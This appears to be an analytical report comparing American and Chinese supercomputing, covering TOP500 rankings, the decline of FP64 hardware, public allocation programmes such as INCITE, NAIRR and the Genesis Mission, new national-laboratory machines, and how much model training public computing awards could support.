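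Many companies and universities own clusters fast enough for the TOP500 list but have not entered them, so a shortage of hardware can't be the main reason for so few new entries. The slowest system on the list ran at 2.86 petaflops, which about 75 H100s in ten servers could reach. Pilz and colleagues explain that an HPL run takes up machines and engineers that a company could use to earn money, and that companies prefer to hide their capacity from competitors. Chinese owners have also entered few machines since 2019.

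Those reasons have applied for years, so they better explain why the number is low than why it has fallen to a record low. The chips may be a more recent cause. A cluster of GB300s would need at least 2,200 GPUs to get onto the list, even if it ran at its full theoretical FP64 speed, because emulated FP64 doesn't count. As companies replace older GPUs with chips like these, fewer of their clusters could achieve a score worth publishing.

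There is less evidence that AI companies are depriving laboratories of chips. 翁 expects the two groups to compete more for the same components, but laboratories are still getting some of the newest AI chips. The US Department of Energy's Lux entered the TOP500 list in 14th place with AMD's MI355X (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

### What first place still measures

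Technology policy researcher Jimmy Goodrich told Reuters that if the big cloud companies submitted their systems, LineShine "would not crack the top five". This is certainly true for AI work, since five American sites each have at least about 70 times LineShine's 16-bit capacity. Whether it is true on HPL depends on the chips, because matching LineShine would take about 58,000 H100s, which several companies have on one site, but 1.7 million GB300s. Google and Amazon also rely heavily on chips they designed for low precision.

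The TOP500 is therefore a poor and worsening guide to national computing power. It is still useful for comparing machines built for simulation, where the two countries are close. The three American exascale machines have a combined HPL score of 4.2 exaflops. China's total is 4.5 exaflops, which includes LineShine's score and unconfirmed scores for OceanLight and Tianhe-3 but excludes CNIS, which has no published score.

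That near-equality matters because AI clusters can't easily take over the laboratories' work. El Capitan's staff run weapons programs in FP64 on a classified network, and a commercial data centre with several tenants would not be acceptable even if its chips were fast enough. A country with a hundred times the AI computing would therefore not automatically have better weapons simulations. But the first Colossus had more FP64 capacity than El Capitan, though it wasn't planned for science, so a government that controlled such a cluster could use it for science.

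### Are chip designers giving up on FP64?

Nvidia's GB300 has almost no native FP64 speed, but the company's next generation, Rubin, returns to 33 trillion operations per second. AMD's specifications show a smaller decline, with the MI355X performing 79 trillion FP64 operations per second on its matrix units, about half as many as the MI300X from 2023.

How much a cut in FP64 speed affects a laboratory depends on its programs. Many spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, so a moderate cut barely slows them. Both the GB200 and the GB300 can read about 8 terabytes per second, or a trillion eight-byte numbers. A program that does two operations on each number, as in the HPCG benchmark, can therefore use at most 2 trillion operations per second. The GB200 can do 20 times that many. The GB300 can do fewer than 2 trillion, so it would slow down even programs that do very little arithmetic.

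Programs that multiply large FP64 matrices, common in chemistry and materials science, lose speed with every cut to FP64 hardware. Their users can use emulation if it proves accurate and fast enough, or choose processors that keep strong FP64 units, as LineShine's designers did.

Laboratories have less influence than they once did over whether manufacturers keep high-precision arithmetic units in their chips. In 2017 the Department of Energy spent $258 million on research contracts to influence the design of commercial chips. Epoch puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 as of June 2026 at $35.8 billion, about 60 times the price of El Capitan. A chip designer that gives up low-precision speed to meet a laboratory's needs risks losing a much larger AI customer.

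## Who can use public supercomputers for AI, and what is being built next

University researchers and small companies can't afford clusters like Colossus 2, so to train a large model they have to rent chips or get time on a public machine. American laboratories give away most of the time on their machines through competitions, and winners pay only if they want to keep their results private. Chinese centres mostly sell time, and city governments often cover part of a customer's bill.

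### American competitions for computing time

The largest competition is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), which the Argonne and Oak Ridge computing facilities run together. For 2027, it is offering up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora. Universities, companies and government agencies in any country can apply. Awards usually range from 500,000 to 2 million node-hours (one node-hour is one node used for one hour). Outside scientists judge each project's likely impact, and laboratory staff check that its code can use the machine well. Applicants can request a little computing time beforehand to gather evidence that it can.

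INCITE received 143 proposals for 2026, requesting a total of 141 million node-hours, and accepted 75 projects, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026). About half of the proposals succeeded, but many potential applicants probably never apply, because they would need a program that already runs on thousands of GPUs.

A smaller competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), favours work related to the Department of Energy's (DOE) missions. The DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* offers 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora for the year from July 2026, which it describes as 10% to 30% of each machine's available time. In the previous round, 56 projects shared 38 million node-hours across all the machines (Department of Energy, 2025), an average of about 680,000 each.

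The ALCC figures give a rough estimate of how far requests for INCITE time exceed supply. If 20 million node-hours are at most 30% of Frontier's time, INCITE's 60% is at least 40 million. The same reasoning gives at least 32 million on Aurora, for a combined minimum of 72 million. If every node ran all year, INCITE's share of the two machines would be about 108 million. Requests were therefore 1.3 to 2 times the supply, ignoring the small contribution of Polaris, an older Argonne machine.

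Simulation probably still takes most of the computing time, although some of it produces data for training AI models. In the alphabetical list of projects from INCITE (2026), AI is central to only two of the first eleven. The others include simulations of atomic nuclei, superconductors and the large-scale structure of the universe. AI is more common among the ten awards that the Oak Ridge facility highlights for 2026, but publicists choose highlights to attract attention. Five of those ten are mainly about AI, and they received 43% of the ten projects' node-hours.

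Companies do win awards of computing time. Qubit Pharmaceuticals, which develops software for drug discovery, is part of a team with 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora. The team will calculate how RNA molecules bind to metal ions, then use the results to train a model that predicts these interactions. Type One Energy, a fusion start-up, has 1.1 million node-hours on Frontier. A company that wants to keep its results private goes through the same review but pays the full cost of the computing.

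No outside team can apply for El Capitan, which has run classified weapons work since 2025.

### How large a model an award could train

The ten highlighted awards average about 1 million node-hours. On Frontier, whose GPUs each have a 16-bit peak of 383 trillion operations per second, this gives:

- 1 million node-hours × 4 GPUs = 4 million GPU-hours
- 4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 383 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^24 operations at full speed
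- 35% of that ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 operations

At six operations per weight per token, the award could train a language model with 21 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that about 20 tokens per weight made the best use of a fixed amount of training computation. By that rule, the award could train a model with about 127 billion weights on 2.5 trillion tokens. Developers now usually train smaller models on more text than the rule suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

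These are upper estimates, since a team also needs time for trial runs and restarts. Training Apertus, the Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, would have taken more than three such awards.

At the speed the AERIS weather model reached, a million node-hours on Aurora would supply 3.6 × 10^24 operations, nearly twice as many as on Frontier. In 2025 INCITE gave Rick Stevens of Argonne 770,000 node-hours on Aurora and 150,000 on Polaris for AuroraGPT, an attempt at a general scientific model. At the AERIS speed, the Aurora hours would supply 2.8 × 10^24 operations, less than half of what Apertus needed.

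Training a model like Grok 4 takes an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, far more than any award provides. The combined time of all 75 INCITE projects for a year would supply only about 40% to 60% of that total.

### The National AI Research Resource

Most academic AI researchers don't have software ready to run on thousands of GPUs. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant for them. The National Science Foundation (NSF) began it as a pilot in January 2024, combining time on government and university machines with contributions from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. A full request needs only a three-page proposal, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025), and teachers can request resources for their classes.

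The NAIRR pilot reached many people with a modest amount of computing. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) counts about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Early in the pilot, *The NAIRR Pilot*, from Georgetown University's CSET, estimated that the machines involved were together equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. AI projects could use them only part of the time, for a total of about 3.2 × 10^24 operations. A million node-hours on Frontier at full speed would supply 5.5 × 10^24 operations, so a typical INCITE award was larger than everything the pilot had then set aside for AI. Partners have since added resources.

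The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that the NSF is making it permanent. In September the agency awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. According to the NSF, the centre will coordinate the partners, run a single website for applications, and train and support users. The money is for making existing machines easier to use, so how much computing each researcher gets will still depend on what agencies and companies contribute.

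### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy has a much larger AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up research by combining AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and instruments. By July 2026 its consortium had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that the government announced the mission's first 278 projects that month, and over $5 billion in federal commitments. Microsoft added $60 million, including $40 million in credit for its own cloud services over three years.

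In October the department awarded a further $159 million to 12 larger projects, an average of about $13 million each. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects. "Super Intelligence" is the department's new name for the AI it wants to use in science, and the term does not mean that it has a machine more capable than people.

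The larger projects mostly apply AI to a particular scientific problem. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer model of its experimental reactor to help its engineers plan operations. A group led by MIT will use AI to speed up calculations of quarks and the force that binds them, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will lead work on running particle accelerators automatically. The mission's goals also include faster weapons design. A university that wants to train a general-purpose language model would have to show how the model served one of these goals.

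### New machines at the national laboratories

According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the department announced nine new supercomputers in late October 2025: two at Oak Ridge, two at Los Alamos and five at Argonne. Berkeley's next machine, Doudna, was announced earlier, in May 2025.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main processors | Planned date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
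| Lux | Oak Ridge | over 4,000 AMD MI355X | early 2026 | 14th on the November TOP500 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | 2028 | planned |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 2026 | no published benchmark result |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | none given | planned |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | from 2027 | planned |
| Doudna | Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | late 2026 | no published benchmark result |

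Lux and Discovery together represent over $1 billion of public and private money. The department has published no price for the Argonne machines.

Lux shows that a laboratory can now build a computer that nearly matches LineShine's peak AI speed but is much slower at simulation. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility lists Lux's HPL score as 0.22 exaflops, a tenth of LineShine's. Each of Lux's 4,000 GPUs can perform 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or half as many at 16 bits. Their combined 16-bit peak is about 10 exaflops, compared with 10.9 for LineShine.

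Discovery, the successor to Frontier, is a more conventional scientific machine. AMD promises "full native FP64 precision" from its chips, so scientists won't need emulation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* gives 2028 as the delivery date.

Solstice would be by far the largest machine for AI at any national laboratory. If each GPU matches Nvidia's B200, its 16-bit peak would be 225 exaflops, a little more than the first Colossus had in March 2025 and about a fifth of what Colossus 2 had in June 2026. Its value for simulation cannot be predicted without knowing which Blackwell GPU it will use. Its FP64 peak would be 4 exaflops with B200s, but only about 0.13 exaflops with the later GB300s.

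Plans for the two Argonne machines remain vague. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* said construction of Equinox would begin immediately, with delivery in 2026, but Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both machines only as "being planned". The department also announced three smaller Nvidia systems for Argonne, Tara, Minerva and Janus, but gave almost no details about them.

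Not all of the machines will be open to outside scientists. Los Alamos will use Mission for classified weapons work and Vision for unclassified research. Berkeley's computing centre mainly serves researchers whose work the Department of Energy funds.

### Companies as investors and customers

The government paid companies to build Frontier and El Capitan and owned all the computing time on both machines, whereas AMD shares the investment in Lux and its capacity. Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half go to the Genesis Mission, and Oak Ridge reserves the other half for paying customers, including AMD. AMD will use some of the time to develop and test its products and will bring in other customers. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, or about 40 nodes running continuously.

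The department's main argument for these deals is speed. It claims they cut the time needed to build a supercomputer from years to months, MeriTalk reports. Lux partly supports this, since it reached the TOP500 thirteen months after its announcement, while Frontier took three years from contract to list. But Lux is a much smaller machine and uses chips that were already on sale. It also missed the early 2026 deployment date that the Department of Energy (2025) had promised, and AMD later expected the first funded projects to start in October.

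The arrangement also gives scientists access to more chips than the government alone has paid for. The Genesis half of Lux provides 14 million GPU-hours a year. If the chips run at 35% of their peak speed, this is about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, enough to train Apertus seven times. Dividing the GPU-hours equally among the mission's 297 projects would give each about 47,000, which is useful for adapting an existing model but not for training a large new one.

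The main objection is that the public can't tell what it is paying for. AIP points out that the announcements don't say how much each company contributes. Lockwood, who has followed the machines closely, says it is unclear who is paying for Solstice, where it will be located and what research it is for. His notes on Lux say that mentions of Oracle, originally a partner, disappeared around early 2026. He also writes that he understands AMD is buying computing time from the laboratory at roughly cost.

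Those gaps matter because the terms determine whether a shared machine is a good deal. If AMD paid for half of Lux and receives half of its time, scientists lose nothing. If it paid much less for the same share, the government is subsidising its product testing. A laboratory might also choose a supplier for the money it offers rather than the suitability of its chips. Government auditors had already criticised the weak comparison of alternatives made before the purchase of El Capitan, when no supplier was sharing the cost. A partnership makes such a comparison harder because each company can offer a different mixture of money, chips and conditions.

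### Public computing in China

China's national supercomputing centres work more like regional utilities. The central government and the host city usually share the cost of construction, and universities, institutes and companies buy time, often with research grants or local support. Customers who can pay can start quickly, without waiting for a yearly competition. But a poorly funded department with a good idea is less likely to get time than it would be in a system that awards time on merit.

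Each centre traditionally had its own accounts, prices and software, so customers tended to use the nearest one. In 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology began connecting the centres through a National Supercomputing Internet, whose website opened in April 2024. Customers in one city can use it to buy computing time and software from a centre in another. In May 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set a wider goal of connecting most of China's public computing under common standards by 2028.

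Such a network helps customers find idle processors, but it can't make distant centres work well as one machine for AI training, because a message between cities 1,000 kilometres apart takes thousands of times longer than one crossing a link inside a supercomputer.

City governments also subsidise computing with vouchers that pay part of a customer's bill. In 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers, about $84 million. Shenzhen has promised up to 500 million yuan a year for training AI models, covering up to half of the cost, or 60% for start-ups. Companies can spend these subsidies on rented AI chips, which suit language models much better than LineShine does.

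Scientific papers are the main public evidence of who uses LineShine. They describe research teams simulating a brain, searching for drugs, modelling magnetic materials and training a model of the forces between atoms. These projects resemble the work on Frontier and Aurora, but they may not be typical of how LineShine is used, because teams publish their largest runs and companies rarely publish.

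Little is known about what will follow LineShine. The Shenzhen centre announced LineShine only two months before it took first place, and CNIS became known through a paper that didn't name its owner. The lack of an announced successor is therefore weak evidence that nobody is building one.

### Can a university or small company train a large model?

In the United States, a university can train a model with about 20 billion weights on one typical INCITE award, and a small company can too if it publishes the results. Such an award is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100-hours. At a price of, say, $2 an hour, renting that much would cost about $3 million, more than most research groups can spend. The main drawbacks for applicants are the preparation and the wait. A team that applied for INCITE by the June 2026 deadline can't start until January 2027, and its planned model may be out of date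 by then.

A company that wants to keep its model private can buy time on Lux. The minimum purchase is 1.4 million GPU-hours, which at 35% of peak would supply about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, or 70% of the computing used to train Apertus. Many small companies couldn't afford the minimum or would need access for longer than six months.

The same million node-hours on China's LineShine would supply only about 0.6 × 10^24 operations, a third as many as on Frontier. A Chinese university or start-up would do better to use a voucher for AI accelerators at a public or commercial centre. The size of the subsidy and the supply of good chips limit how much computing it can get this way, which is why larger Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

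No outside team can currently train a model as large as Grok 4 on either country's public machines. Solstice could change this for a few American projects. If Argonne gave one team a tenth of the machine for a year, the team could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations at 35% of peak, half the estimate for Grok 4. Neither Argonne nor the Department of Energy has announced how much of Solstice outside researchers will be able to use.
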